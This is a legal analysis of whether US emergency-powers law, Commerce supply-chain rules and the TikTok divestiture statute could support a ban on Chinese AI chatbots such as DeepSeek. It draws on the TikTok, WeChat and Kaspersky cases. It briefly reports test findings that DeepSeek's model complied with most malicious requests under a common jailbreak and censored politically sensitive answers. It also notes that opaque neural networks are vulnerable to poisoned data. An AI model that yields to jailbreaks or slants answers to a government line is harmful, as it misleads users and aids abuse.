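# US supply-chain rules, IEEPA emergency powers and Chinese AI models and apps

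## IEEPA and the TikTok and WeChat bans of 2020

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is a 1977 US law that lets the president block or regulate transactions involving foreign interests after declaring a national emergency. It is the main legal basis for American economic sanctions. In August 2020 President Donald Trump used it to order bans on two Chinese phone apps, the video-sharing app TikTok and the messaging app WeChat. Federal judges had blocked both bans by the end of October.

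Chinese AI has reopened the question of how far IEEPA reaches. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that parts of the administration had tried to impose de facto bans on foreign open-source models, and that the release of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, revived the effort in July 2026. Bloomberg's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) reported in April of that year that a draft House bill would prompt officials to consider IEEPA sanctions on Chinese firms that improperly copy American models.

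Whether a ban would be lawful depends heavily on which form of Chinese AI the government targets. One form is a service hosted by the developer, such as the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Users send prompts to the developer's servers through an app, a website or an API (a connection for other software), and the servers send back answers.

An American company can also run a Chinese model on its own servers, so prompts need not leave the country. According to The Decoder's summary of the Axios report, officials have considered an executive order that would impose security requirements and liability on US companies that host Chinese models.

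Anyone can download DeepSeek's models and Kimi K3 as weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and run them at home or in a company data centre. This could make an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*.

The 2020 cases are most directly relevant to hosted Chinese chatbots. Like TikTok and WeChat, these are Chinese-owned services that move Americans' words and pictures across a border.

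### How IEEPA works

IEEPA grew out of distrust of emergencies declared by presidents. Its predecessor, the Trading with the Enemy Act, dates from the First World War, and Franklin Roosevelt used it to close the banks in 1933. Horowitz and Check write in *TikTok v. Trump and the Uncertain Future of National Security-Based Restrictions* that a congressional committee discovered four decades later that the country had been in a state of emergency since 1933. Congress wrote IEEPA to keep the economic powers but require a procedure for using them.

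To use IEEPA, the president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy, and the threat must come wholly or substantially from abroad. The law then covers property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest", as long as the property or the person dealing in it is subject to US jurisdiction. The president can investigate, regulate or prohibit almost any dealing in that property, including its use, transfer and import, and can delegate this authority to a department such as Commerce.

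A hosted Chinese service easily meets the property condition because a Chinese company owns the app and runs the servers. It is harder to say what interest the developer still has in a copy of its model that an American has downloaded for free.

Trump based the August 2020 TikTok and WeChat bans on a national emergency he had already declared in Executive Order 13873 in May 2019. The emergency concerned information and communications technology and services (ICTS) from suppliers that foreign adversaries own, control or direct. The order named no country or company. Trump renewed the emergency in May 2020, and Commerce's later supply-chain rules are also based on it.

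### The two exceptions

IEEPA also lists things the president may not "regulate or prohibit, directly or indirectly". Two of them decided the TikTok cases.

The older exception, in IEEPA since 1977, protects postal, telegraphic, telephonic "or other personal communication" that does not involve "a transfer of anything of value". Congress added the newer one, the informational-materials exception or Berman Amendment, in 1988, after customs officers seized magazines and books from embargoed countries and the Treasury restricted how Americans could pay for Cuban publications. Until then, courts had generally let sanctions interfere with publications if the interference was incidental to a trade measure, a defence Congress removed by including the word "indirectly".

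In 1994 Congress widened the exception. It now covers the import or export of "any information or informational materials", commercial or not, "regardless of format or medium of transmission". The statute gives a non-exhaustive list of examples, including publications, films, CD-ROMs, artworks and news wire feeds. According to the accompanying conference report, Congress intended the exception to be broad.

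The exception does not protect two kinds of exports. The first is exports already restricted by certain export-control provisions, though some of those provisions count only where their controls serve nonproliferation or antiterrorism policy. The second is exports involving acts that the espionage chapter of the criminal code forbids. These limits might reach sensitive information that an American types into a foreign chatbot, but as worded they do not apply to the chatbot's answer, which is an import.

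### The TikTok cases

On August 6, 2020, Trump signed one order against WeChat and another against TikTok and its Beijing-based owner, ByteDance. The TikTok order cited the risk that the Chinese Communist Party might obtain Americans' data, including the locations of federal employees and material for blackmail, and might use the app to censor content and spread disinformation. A separate order on August 14 required ByteDance to sell its US operations.

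On September 18 Commerce listed the transactions it would prohibit. It would bar app stores from distributing or updating TikTok after September 27. From November 12 it would also bar anyone from supplying the app with internet hosting, content delivery or direct network connections, or from using its code in other software in the United States. Commerce said that the list covered only "business-to-business transactions" and left users free to exchange whatever they liked, but without hosting they could not have exchanged anything on the app.

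Judge Carl Nichols, of the federal court in Washington, heard argument on September 27 and ruled the same day, hours before the app-store ban was to start. He rejected the business-to-business defence. In *TikTok Inc. v. Trump*, Nichols (2020) reasoned that TikTok's videos are much like the films, photographs and news feeds listed in the statute, and that the ban regulated them at least indirectly because its purpose and effect were to reduce the number of Americans sharing them to zero.

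The government also warned that this reading would create an IEEPA-free zone in which a foreign adversary could dominate the country's data services. Nichols thought the concern had some merit but found no support for it in the text, since Congress had protected news wires, which an adversary could equally exploit. He also did not accept that ordinary users' clips could fall under the espionage carve-out. He blocked only the app-store ban, because the other prohibitions would not take effect for another six weeks.

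On October 30, Judge Wendy Beetlestone of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania enjoined the Commerce Department's entire list of TikTok prohibitions nationwide. The case, *Marland v. Trump* (2020), was brought by three people who made their living from TikTok videos. The government argued that a restriction violates IEEPA's exception for informational materials only if it is aimed at those materials. Beetlestone answered that Congress had rejected that argument in 1988 and that the test is a restriction's effect. The list would cut off more than 100 million American users from each other and from some 600 million users abroad, an effect she considered in no way "tangential". She answered the government's objection about an IEEPA-free zone by saying that Congress had created one on purpose.

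On December 7, Nichols returned to the November prohibitions in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020). His opinion is the most careful of the TikTok opinions, and it reasons differently from Beetlestone's. Nichols agreed with the government that a regulator can regulate something "indirectly" only if it is aiming at that thing. On that reading, a burden on something the regulator was not aiming at is incidental and lawful.

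To find the object, he looked at the goals officials had stated when they acted. He was following *Walsh v. Brady*, a 1991 appeals-court ruling about a man who wanted to travel to Cuba to buy posters. That court upheld the travel restrictions because their stated goals, depriving Cuba of hard currency and making a political statement, were unrelated to posters.

The government lost the case even though it won the legal point. The president's order and Commerce's memorandum stated two goals, to stop data from flowing to China and to stop propaganda from entering the United States. Commerce had described the data as "text, images, video, and audio". Both goals therefore concerned informational materials, despite what the government's lawyers later said about commercial transactions.

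In Nichols's example, IEEPA might allow the government to close the *New York Times* for smuggling drugs along with its newspapers, but it would not allow closing the paper to keep out Russian propaganda, even if officials did so by forbidding ink suppliers to deal with it.

Nichols also found that the ban probably violated the personal-communications exception. The government objected that users' messages are valuable to TikTok. Nichols replied that letters and phone calls are also valuable to the companies that carry them, so "value" in the statute must mean value passing between the people communicating. Horowitz and Check call this part of the decision unstable because user data plainly has commercial and intelligence value. It does, but Nichols did not deny that the data was valuable to TikTok. Their criticism works only if value to the carrier counts, and in that case the exception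 would protect hardly any phone calls or letters.

On a second, independent ground, Nichols held that Commerce had probably acted arbitrarily under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make decisions. Commerce had not considered the obvious alternative of imposing the ban only if the ByteDance sale talks failed, although its own memorandum said that a complete sale would remove the risk. The December order blocked the whole list a second time, in case the government got the Pennsylvania injunction lifted on appeal.

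### The WeChat case

The first of the 2020 injunctions, which blocked the WeChat ban, rested on the Constitution instead. WeChat, owned by the Chinese company Tencent, had about 19 million regular users in the United States. Many were Chinese speakers with family in China, where the government blocks Facebook, WhatsApp and Twitter. One plaintiff, Elaine Peng, ran a mental-health charity. Most of its roughly 400 clients were elderly, spoke little English, or both. She had tried to move them to other apps and mostly failed.

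Commerce's WeChat list resembled its TikTok list but also included a ban on payments, and Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said publicly that it would shut the app down "for all practical purposes".

On September 19, 2020, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found "serious questions" under the First Amendment in *U.S. WeChat Users Alliance v. Trump*. The users who sued had no real substitute for WeChat, so closing it looked like censorship or a prior restraint, which is a ban on speech before it occurs.

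Beeler reached the same result under the more lenient test for rules that apply regardless of content, which may not burden much more speech than their purpose requires and must leave people other ways to communicate. She accepted that China's activities raise serious security concerns, but found that the government had offered "scant little evidence" that banning WeChat for everyone would address them. She also saw obvious, less restrictive alternatives, such as keeping the app off government devices, as Australia had done, or dealing with data security directly. Tencent had proposed a separate US version of the app with added security measures, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Justice Department asks judge to allow U.S. to bar WeChat*.

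The WeChat users' IEEPA claim was less successful. It relied on the personal-communications exception, and Beeler could not conclude on the record before her that withdrawing technical support from an app "prohibits personal communication". Eight days later, Nichols decided that the same exception probably protected TikTok's users. Beeler did not rule on the informational-materials exception, which matters most for AI, so her decision is not authority either way on that exception.

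Her injunction covered the six prohibitions that Commerce had spelled out, and it stayed in force. The government submitted more evidence, but she found that this did "not meaningfully alter" its earlier case, CBS News reported. In October a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court also declined to suspend the injunction. The panel said only that the government had not shown an "imminent, irreparable injury", according to The Washington Times (2020), and did not decide who was right.

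No appeals court ever decided whether the bans were lawful. President Joe Biden withdrew both app orders in June 2021, and the parties then agreed to drop the appeals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Restricting TikTok (Part I)* (2023). That left preliminary rulings by trial judges, which bind no other court, and some of them applied a low standard. Beetlestone needed only a "reasonable probability" that the plaintiffs would win, which in her circuit can be less than even odds. Beeler needed the users to raise serious questions about the merits and show that the balance of hardship tipped sharply towards them. Even so, the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, thought it likely that the same two exceptions would limit Commerce's supply-chain rules.

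### Are a chatbot's answers informational materials?

If Commerce used IEEPA to ban DeepSeek's chatbot, much of the TikTok reasoning would apply, including the reasoning about the government's motives. In a 2025 report on DeepSeek, summarised by the law firm Mintz (2025), a House committee accuses the company of sending Americans' chat histories, device details and typing patterns to China, and of altering or suppressing answers on politically sensitive topics in 85% of cases. The TikTok order failed because it rested on the same two complaints, that data was going out and propaganda was coming in.

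TikTok's users upload videos they have made, often before opening the app, while a chatbot generates its answer only after someone asks for it. This difference matters because a Treasury sanctions regulation written for Iran denies protection to informational materials "not fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction, and to services that help create them.

In 2011 the Third Circuit, the appeals court above Beetlestone, upheld the regulation in *United States v. Amirnazmi*. It read the rule as letting the president restrict material custom-made for a particular buyer, but not mass-produced material. This distinction is the government's best argument for restricting chatbots, because a chatbot writes to one user's specification and delivers the result only to that user. That is closer to hiring a foreign consultant than to buying the consultant's book. Nichols's September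 answer to the Treasury rule, that people can film a video first and post it later, does not help the case for exempting chatbots.

The users' side has a good reply, because the statute protects "any information" and sets no condition on when it was written. A news wire feed, which Congress listed by name, consists mostly of stories not yet written when the customer signs up, and the Treasury rule itself makes an exception for prepaid magazine subscriptions. In any case, the chatbot's text is complete on the foreign server before it crosses the border, so it already exists when the user imports it.

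Beetlestone also interpreted *Amirnazmi* in light of its purpose. The Third Circuit could leave custom work unprotected because restricting it has little effect on the wider exchange of information. She did not think the same was true of closing a platform with 100 million American users. A ban on a popular chatbot would fall between these two cases, since each answer is private but the service is a mass product.

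The users seem to have the better case under the statute's text. The government now has some precedent on its side, which it lacked against TikTok, but that precedent is shaky. In *Amirnazmi*, the Third Circuit deferred to the Treasury's interpretation, and the Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024 in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*. *Amirnazmi* still binds judges in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, but judges elsewhere have less reason to follow it. Nichols, in Washington, had already refused to treat the Treasury rule as decisive, because restricting services can indirectly control information.

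Much would then depend on the reasons officials gave for a ban. If they banned the chatbot because its answers are propaganda, they could hardly argue that the answers are not information. A case based on data alone would be only slightly safer, because chat histories are text and Nichols treated users' text as informational material. Device details and typing rhythms are harder to classify that way. Nichols also accepted that fighting cyber-espionage is a legitimate aim under IEEPA, so a narrow order about spying, backed by evidence, might pass his test. It could still fail Beetlestone's test, which is based on the order's effects.

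The other arguments from 2020 are weaker for a chatbot. TikTok carried messages between its users, whereas DeepSeek's users exchange messages with the company's own system. A subscription fee, or a prompt that the developer can use for training, therefore transfers value between the parties to the conversation. Nichols said the personal-communications exception does not cover communications that involve such a transfer, and it is doubtful that an exchange with a machine is "personal communication" at all.

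The First Amendment argument is also somewhat weaker for DeepSeek's chatbot. Beeler's ruling depended on people like Peng's clients, who had no substitute for WeChat, but DeepSeek's users could quickly switch to an American chatbot.

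## Commerce's supply-chain rules from 2021 to early 2025

President Biden withdrew the TikTok and WeChat orders in June 2021 and replaced them with a review procedure. He issued Executive Order 14034 on June 9, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Finalizes ICTS Supply Chain Rule*. The order told the Commerce Department to consider the risks of "connected software applications" and take "appropriate action" under its existing supply-chain rules, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *Commerce Issues Final Rule Targeting Connected Software Applications*. The order did not ban any app.

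The U.S. Department of Commerce had published those rules on January 19, 2021, the last full day of Trump's first term. Its *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2021) warns that phone apps can capture users' locations and browsing histories, which a foreign adversary could use to track or blackmail Americans. That passage does not repeat the TikTok order's complaints about censorship and propaganda.

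Commerce explicitly added apps to the rules in June 2023 and finalised the whole procedure in December 2024, effective February 4, 2025. The rules are now part 791 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. When Commerce explained the 2023 change in the Federal Register (2023), it interpreted Biden's order as only clarifying that apps fall within the emergency Trump declared in 2019, so it claimed no new source of power over them.

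### What Commerce can reach

The rules apply to any "ICTS transaction", which means any acquisition, importation, transfer, installation or use of, or "dealing in", information and communications technology or services. That includes software updates and hosting apps for download.

A connected software application is software "designed to be used on an end-point computing device", such as a phone or laptop, that can collect, process or transmit data over the internet. This includes phone apps and web-based applications. Until December 2024, an app also needed more than a million American users to count. Commerce dropped that threshold because an app with few users could still be dangerous if those users had access to sensitive government information.

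The *ICTS Transaction Review Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) lists artificial intelligence as a covered technology in its own right. Two of its definitions are important for AI services. "Importation" means bringing foreign technology into the country "regardless of the means of conveyance, including via electronic transmission", and "dealing in" includes "buying, selling, reselling, receiving, licensing, or acquiring" it.

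Commerce included the word "receiving" deliberately. Some companies had asked it to limit "dealing in" to financial transactions, but it refused because suppliers sometimes give technology away, as it explained in the Federal Register (2024). Its examples were free tax and antivirus services, and the same reasoning applies equally to a free chatbot.

Morrison Foerster's *Commerce Issues First-Ever ICTS “Final Determination” Banning Kaspersky Cybersecurity Products* describes the result as a "nearly infinite universe of covered transactions." That fairly describes what Commerce may look at, but Commerce has to complete the rest of the procedure before it can ban anything.

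### How a review works

The Secretary of Commerce can start a review on the department's own initiative, after a referral from another agency, or based on information from a private company.

1. Commerce checks that the transaction is covered. It must involve a person or property under US jurisdiction, a listed technology, and property in which a foreign country or national has any interest, direct or indirect. Some part of it must also have happened on or after January 19, 2021.
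2. Commerce looks for a link to a foreign adversary. The test is whether someone under an adversary's ownership, control, jurisdiction or direction designed, developed, manufactured or supplied the technology. A company with its headquarters in China meets it. Operating or updating the technology also counts as supplying it.
3. Commerce decides whether the transaction poses an "undue or unacceptable risk". Executive Order 13873 gives three grounds: sabotage of American technology, catastrophic effects on critical infrastructure or the digital economy, and any other unacceptable risk to national security or Americans' safety. For an app, Commerce may consider who uses it, what data it collects, whether it enables espionage, whether outsiders audit it, and whether outsiders could verify a fix.
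4. Commerce sends its assessment to other agencies, including the Justice, Defense and Treasury departments. They have 21 days to comment, and Commerce can go ahead whatever they reply.
5. Commerce writes an initial determination, which proposes either a ban or conditions for allowing the transaction. It must give the factual basis but may not include classified information. The agencies get at least 21 days' notice before Commerce serves it on the supplier.
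6. The supplier has 30 days to dispute the findings or propose safeguards, and can ask for up to 30 more. It has no right to see the government's evidence.
7. Commerce seeks the agencies' agreement, treating 14 days of silence as consent, and issues a final determination. The deadline is 180 days after it served the initial one, but the Secretary can extend it.

The Secretary may depart from these steps if following them all would probably cause "unusual and extraordinary harm" to national security.

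Once Commerce has banned a transaction, taking part in it is an IEEPA violation. The maximum civil penalty is $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Wilful violators face up to 20 years in prison. The definition of a party to a transaction includes the "end user", so a Commerce order could in principle make it illegal for ordinary people to use an app.

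In December 2024, Commerce dropped the rules' reference to the "least restrictive means" of dealing with a risk and referred instead to whatever means the Secretary "assesses to be necessary". It said that Executive Order 13873 does not require the least restrictive option. That may be right about the order, but the change could still cause trouble in court. An agency cannot waive the First Amendment, and Judge Beeler had blocked the WeChat ban partly because the government had passed over narrower alternatives.

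### Kaspersky: an order against one supplier

A review normally leads to an order against one company. By December 2024, every Commerce review had covered the technology that a single supplier provided to Americans. Commerce completed the first in June 2024, when it banned antivirus software from Kaspersky, a Russian company.

The Kaspersky case took almost three years. The Justice Department referred it to Commerce in August 2021, Commerce subpoenaed the company in May 2022, and the company received the initial determination in October 2023. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo signed the final determination on June 14, 2024.

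Commerce based the ban on three findings in the *Final Determination* (2024) of its Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the programme. First, Kaspersky is subject to Russian law and must comply with requests from the FSB, Russia's security service, and the company did not dispute this. Second, its software could expose Americans' sensitive data, because antivirus programs run in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and can inspect everything on the machine. Third, the same access would let Kaspersky install malicious code, or leave a chosen customer exposed to a new virus by withholding updates.

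All three findings concern what Russia could do through Kaspersky. The public document gives no example of the company spying on an American customer or sabotaging a machine, and Commerce evidently did not think it needed one. Commerce also rejected Kaspersky's offers to change its American staffing and operations, because employees in Russia would still have had technical access.

From July 20, 2024, Kaspersky could not make new agreements with Americans for the banned products. From September 29, it could no longer send updates to existing customers or run its data-collection network on American machines. Reselling the products and building Kaspersky's antivirus code into other products also became illegal on that date. The order did not require existing customers to remove the software, although it would soon have been of little use without updates.

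Commerce's ban on Kaspersky software does not apply to the Russian company's threat-intelligence, training and consulting services "that are purely informational or educational in nature", so Americans can still buy its reports about viruses. Commerce gave no reason for this exclusion, but it closely resembles IEEPA's exception for informational materials.

### Connected vehicles: a rule for a whole industry

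Executive Order 13873 also lets Commerce write a rule for a class of technology, whoever supplies it. Companies must then check for themselves whether their products comply. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security issued such a rule for cars, *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain*, published on January 16, 2025.

The rule covers the vehicle connectivity system, which is the hardware and software that let a car communicate with the outside world by mobile network, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or satellite. It also covers the software, but not the hardware, of the automated driving system. Carmakers may not knowingly import or sell cars containing software for either system from suppliers with links to China or Russia, and importers may not bring in connectivity hardware from those suppliers. Carmakers under Chinese or Russian control may not sell cars with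 these systems in the United States, even if every part comes from elsewhere.

In September 2024, Commerce proposed starting the software restrictions and the ban on Chinese and Russian carmakers with model year 2027. The hardware ban would start with model year 2030, or on January 1, 2029 for parts not tied to a model year. The final rule kept those dates.

The risk findings resemble those in the Kaspersky case. Commerce found that China and Russia could extract sensitive data from cars and take control of them remotely. It relied on Chinese laws that compel companies to help the security services and on a regulation that requires them to report software flaws to the authorities before fixing them. One commenter objected that the threats were hypothetical. The Bureau of Industry and Security agreed that many of them were "forward-looking" and said it wanted to act before anyone exploited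 them.

One passage could be reused almost word for word against Chinese AI models. Commerce observed that modern driving software can include a neural network, and that no single line of code determines how the network responds to a given situation. Even a carmaker buying the software probably does not know everything it was trained on. Commerce concluded that this opacity makes such systems "inherently vulnerable" to poisoned data and to failures in specific scenarios. This is an argument against the model itself, so it would apply even if no data went back to China.

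The vehicle rule's definition of covered software excludes open-source software, meaning programs whose full human-readable source code anyone can use, modify and redistribute. The exclusion does not cover code that a company modifies for proprietary purposes and does not share. Commerce excluded open-source software even though it had named open-source components as one place where an attacker could tamper with a car's software. The exclusion applies only to the vehicle rule, and part 791 has no general exemption for open-source software.

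A class rule could cover all Chinese chatbots, whereas an order against DeepSeek would cover only DeepSeek's. A class rule would not necessarily take longer, either. The vehicle rule took less than eleven months from Commerce's first request for public comment in March 2024, far less time than the Kaspersky case.

### A DeepSeek app under review

If Commerce reviewed DeepSeek's phone app, the first two steps would be easy. The app collects and transmits data over the internet, Americans use it, and it provides an AI service. A Chinese company owns it, which satisfies the foreign-interest requirement, and downloading it for free still counts as "receiving" it. Because DeepSeek has its headquarters in China, Commerce would not need to investigate secret shareholdings or party committees to establish the foreign-adversary link.

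Commerce would need evidence for the third step, and the Kaspersky decision would help only up to a point. The argument about jurisdiction applies directly, since Commerce has already found that Chinese companies must cooperate with the state's security services. The argument about data applies fairly well, because people tell chatbots about their health, their employers and their unfinished code. The House committee's allegations about chat histories and typing patterns would also become part of the record. Commerce would still have to establish what data the app collects, where the data goes and who can read it.

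The sabotage argument is much weaker. Antivirus software can access the whole machine, whereas an ordinary phone app is restricted by the phone's operating system. To show a comparable danger, Commerce would need technical evidence, such as a hidden function in the app or a realistic way for an update to bypass those restrictions. It could also argue that the model might write insecure code for American programmers, but it would have to test for that.

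DeepSeek might offer to store American data in the United States and let outsiders audit the app. Commerce could reject this offer, as it rejected Kaspersky's proposals, if engineers in China kept access, but it would have to give reasons. A complete separation from the Chinese parent would be harder to reject. Commerce overlooked an obvious alternative with TikTok, which would be harder to do under the current procedure because the department has to address whatever the company submits.

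The remaining steps would mostly just take time. Commerce could serve the initial determination on DeepSeek alone, without trying to find the app's users. If the agencies and the company used all the time allowed and nobody got an extension, the waiting periods would total 86 days. Gathering the evidence would probably take much longer, judging by the Kaspersky case.

### Do IEEPA's exceptions still apply?

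The main legal objection to such a ban is that the IEEPA exceptions that defeated the TikTok ban should bind Commerce too. Commerce has its power only because the president delegated it, and the president has it only because of IEEPA. The president cannot delegate power that Congress withheld, even if Commerce follows a more careful review procedure.

Commerce's own definitions strengthen the objection. IEEPA's exception covers imports in any medium, and Commerce counts electronic transmission as importation. If Commerce regulates an online chatbot service as an import, it can hardly deny that the chatbot's answers are imports too.

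Commerce did not discuss IEEPA's exceptions in its 2023 explanation of the app rule or in its 2024 replies to public comments. It came closest when some commenters asked it to exclude transactions involving information in the public domain. Commerce adopted no further exclusions and said in the Federal Register that it would consider them if experience showed that certain transactions posed no undue risk. Such exclusions would depend on Commerce's assessment of risk, whereas IEEPA's exception protects informational materials whether or not Commerce considers them risky.

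The government's best reply is that part 791 concerns access to data and control of software, not content. The specific criteria for apps support this, since they cover users, data, espionage and auditing but not propaganda or political censorship. Under Nichols's December 2020 test, an order aimed at spyware or malicious updates should therefore be lawful even if it incidentally stops some information from crossing the border. The objection is also too broad if it treats all data as information, because a virus update would then be exempt.

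This reply works well for antivirus software and cars. A Bluetooth module isn't a source of Russian or Chinese views, and Commerce could ban Kaspersky's software while still allowing the sale of its reports. Commerce can't separate a chatbot from its information in the same way, because the answers are the product. An exclusion for "purely informational" services would exempt most of what DeepSeek's app does, while a ban without that exclusion would cut off all of it.

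Protecting data is also a weaker legal justification than it looks, because most of what a chatbot collects is text. Commerce would do better to base its case on control of the device and covert collection of technical data, though its evidence is likely to be weakest there. Even an order based on those grounds could fail Beetlestone's effects test.

No court appears to have ruled on the Kaspersky ban or the vehicle rule. A ruling for the government on either one would show that Commerce can use IEEPA against risky software, but it would do little to settle whether Commerce can use it against a product that consists of text.

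## DeepSeek, the TikTok ruling and the data rule in 2025

On January 17, 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a statute that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose its American distribution. Three days later, DeepSeek released R1, the model that made its chatbot popular in the United States. Opponents of Chinese AI now had a new target in DeepSeek and, in the TikTok ruling, a precedent for restricting a Chinese app without relying on IEEPA.

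### The case against DeepSeek's hosted service

In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China called DeepSeek "a profound threat to our nation's security". Its strongest evidence concerns how the app handles users' data. DeepSeek acknowledges in its privacy policy that it sends this data to China, where the law compels companies to share data with the authorities. The committee also cited security researchers who found that the app sent much of the data without proper encryption, so others could intercept it.

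The evidence about who receives the data is weaker. The security company Feroot found code in DeepSeek's web login page that links to China Mobile, a state-owned carrier on the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies. The House Select Committee on China conceded that "the extent of data transmission remains unconfirmed". Its press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), omits this caveat and states that DeepSeek "covertly funnels American user data to the Chinese Communist Party". The committee showed that Chinese officials could demand Americans' chats but gave no example of them doing so.

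The committee's 85% figure for censorship of politically sensitive topics comes from Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI models. Someone asking for help with a spreadsheet might never notice the censorship, but it is deliberate, because Chinese rules require AI-generated content to reflect "core socialist values".

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published tests of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. It found that they repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American models it used for comparison. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safety training, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. These results don't show what DeepSeek does with users' data.

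The alleged military ties are the weakest part of the case. The committee noted that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, studied under a professor whose research includes drone swarms, and that the company operates in a state-subsidised technology corridor and has links to a state-backed laboratory. None of this shows that DeepSeek works for the army or the intelligence services. The committee also accused DeepSeek of distillation and of using restricted Nvidia chips, but those complaints are about how it built the model, not the danger to its users.

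Most of the committee's recommendations concern export controls and preparing the United States for advances in AI. The committee also proposed that the federal government stop buying Chinese models and keep them off its own devices, but it proposed no other limits on their use in the United States, such as a nationwide ban on the app.

Privacy advocates accept part of the hawks' case. McBrien, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, agreed that TikTok threatens privacy but argued that it is far from alone, and that singling it out would do little to protect anyone (*In TikTok v. Garland, Supreme Court Sends Good Vibes for Privacy Laws*, 2025). The same criticism fits a ban on DeepSeek. It is a good argument for a general privacy law but a weak one against a ban in court, because the Supreme Court had just held that the government need not solve a whole problem at once.

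### TikTok v. Garland

That case concerned the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act of 2024 (PAFACA). The act bars app stores and internet hosting companies from distributing or supporting a covered app in the United States unless its owner sells it. TikTok and a group of its users argued that the law violated the First Amendment.

In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied. It then used intermediate scrutiny, the more lenient test, which requires an important government interest unrelated to suppressing speech. Judge Beeler had applied the same test to the WeChat ban.

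The concern about data collection met that requirement. The Court reasoned that Congress could want to keep the personal data of 170 million Americans away from China regardless of what their videos were about. TikTok's data included locations, private messages and typing rhythms. If a user shared a contact list, the data also included details of people who had never installed the app.

TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand the data because it had better ways to spy. The justices deferred to the government's prediction and did not require proof that China had already used TikTok in this way. They also said Congress did not have to try disclosure rules or data-sharing limits first, because intermediate scrutiny does not require the least restrictive option. PAFACA was easier to uphold because it imposed what they called a "conditional ban", which would end if ByteDance sold the app.

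The government's second reason for the law was that China could secretly manipulate what Americans saw. TikTok argued that this was an objection to content and should trigger strict scrutiny, a test that few laws survive. The Court did not decide the point, because it found that Congress would have passed PAFACA because of the data concerns alone. That finding is debatable, since *House Report 118-417* lists propaganda alongside data collection and espionage as reasons for the bill. The appeals court in Washington had accepted both reasons, even while assuming that strict scrutiny applied.

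Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the outcome but was glad his colleagues had not endorsed the manipulation argument. "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion,'" he wrote. He also doubted that the law was content-neutral, though he thought the danger of spying justified it under any test.

The Court had only a week between argument and decision. It stressed the "inherent narrowness" of its ruling and said a law aimed at any other speaker would need "a distinct inquiry". It relied only on the public record and did not consider the government's classified evidence.

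### How a DeepSeek ban would compare

DeepSeek has far fewer American users than TikTok had. The committee put the number at "millions", citing a news article about downloads, but people who download an app often stop using it. A smaller audience weakens the government's claim that the service is a mass surveillance risk, but it also means a ban would silence less speech.

DeepSeek's data is at least as sensitive per person as TikTok's, because people tell chatbots things they would not post in a video. The committee's complaint about typing patterns also matches one the Court accepted about TikTok. But the committee did not allege that DeepSeek takes contact lists, which Gorsuch considered important because they exposed people who had never consented.

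The government's record on DeepSeek is much less extensive than the one on TikTok. Officials negotiated with ByteDance for two years over a security agreement before deciding that no agreement would work. For DeepSeek, Congress has a short committee report that relies heavily on journalists and security companies. A court would probably still defer to a reasonable prediction about Chinese data demands, but it would have less reason to accept that only a ban would work.

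Divestiture would also be awkward. ByteDance had an American operation with creators and advertisers that someone might want to buy. DeepSeek's service consists largely of a model and servers in China, and any American company can already run the published model without buying anything. The government could argue that users would therefore lose little from a ban, since an American host could give them similar answers. But because American companies can run the model themselves, a ban that also covered them would be hard to defend on data grounds.

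Lawmakers could also weaken their own case by relying too heavily on concerns about propaganda. The committee said Congress had so far focused on data and security, then urged Americans to worry about manipulated answers too. If manipulation became the main reason for a ban, a court would have to decide whether it was a sufficient reason, a question the justices avoided in the TikTok case. DeepSeek could not claim First Amendment rights for what it does in China, but its American users could claim a right to receive its answers.

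The Supreme Court's TikTok ruling doesn't remove the legal obstacle to a ban under IEEPA. The Court treated data collection as a reason unrelated to content, even though the data included private messages. Judge Nichols had treated users' messages and videos as informational materials, which IEEPA protects whether or not officials object to their content. Both positions can be right because the First Amendment and IEEPA impose different limits.

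### Does PAFACA already cover DeepSeek?

PAFACA names ByteDance and TikTok, but the president can also designate other apps. The definitions in a note to the U.S. Code's *Prohibition on transfer of personally identifiable sensitive data of United States individuals* (2024) set several conditions for such designations.

Foreign-adversary control is easy to establish. A company counts as foreign-adversary controlled if it has its headquarters in China, as DeepSeek does, or if Chinese owners hold at least 20% of it.

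The app must have more than a million monthly active users in at least two of the three months before the president's decision. Congress did not limit this count to Americans, although it did so when it set the penalties. DeepSeek easily meets the threshold if users worldwide count, but if only Americans count, the government would need usage figures rather than download counts.

The company must also let users create accounts "to generate, share, and view" text, images or similar content. DeepSeek offers accounts, and its users generate and view text. Sharing is the difficulty, because Congress also required that at least one user be able to produce or distribute content that other users can view, and that at least one be able to view content that other users generated.

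An ordinary chatbot does neither, because no other user sees the prompt or the answer. The Congressional Research Service (2024) likewise describes the general test as covering apps that let users "share content with each other". The government might argue that prompts used in training eventually influence what other people read, but that interpretation is too broad. A public gallery of conversations would be different, and so might a button that publishes a chat to other users. Since the statute requires only "1 or more users", even a little-used feature could be enough.

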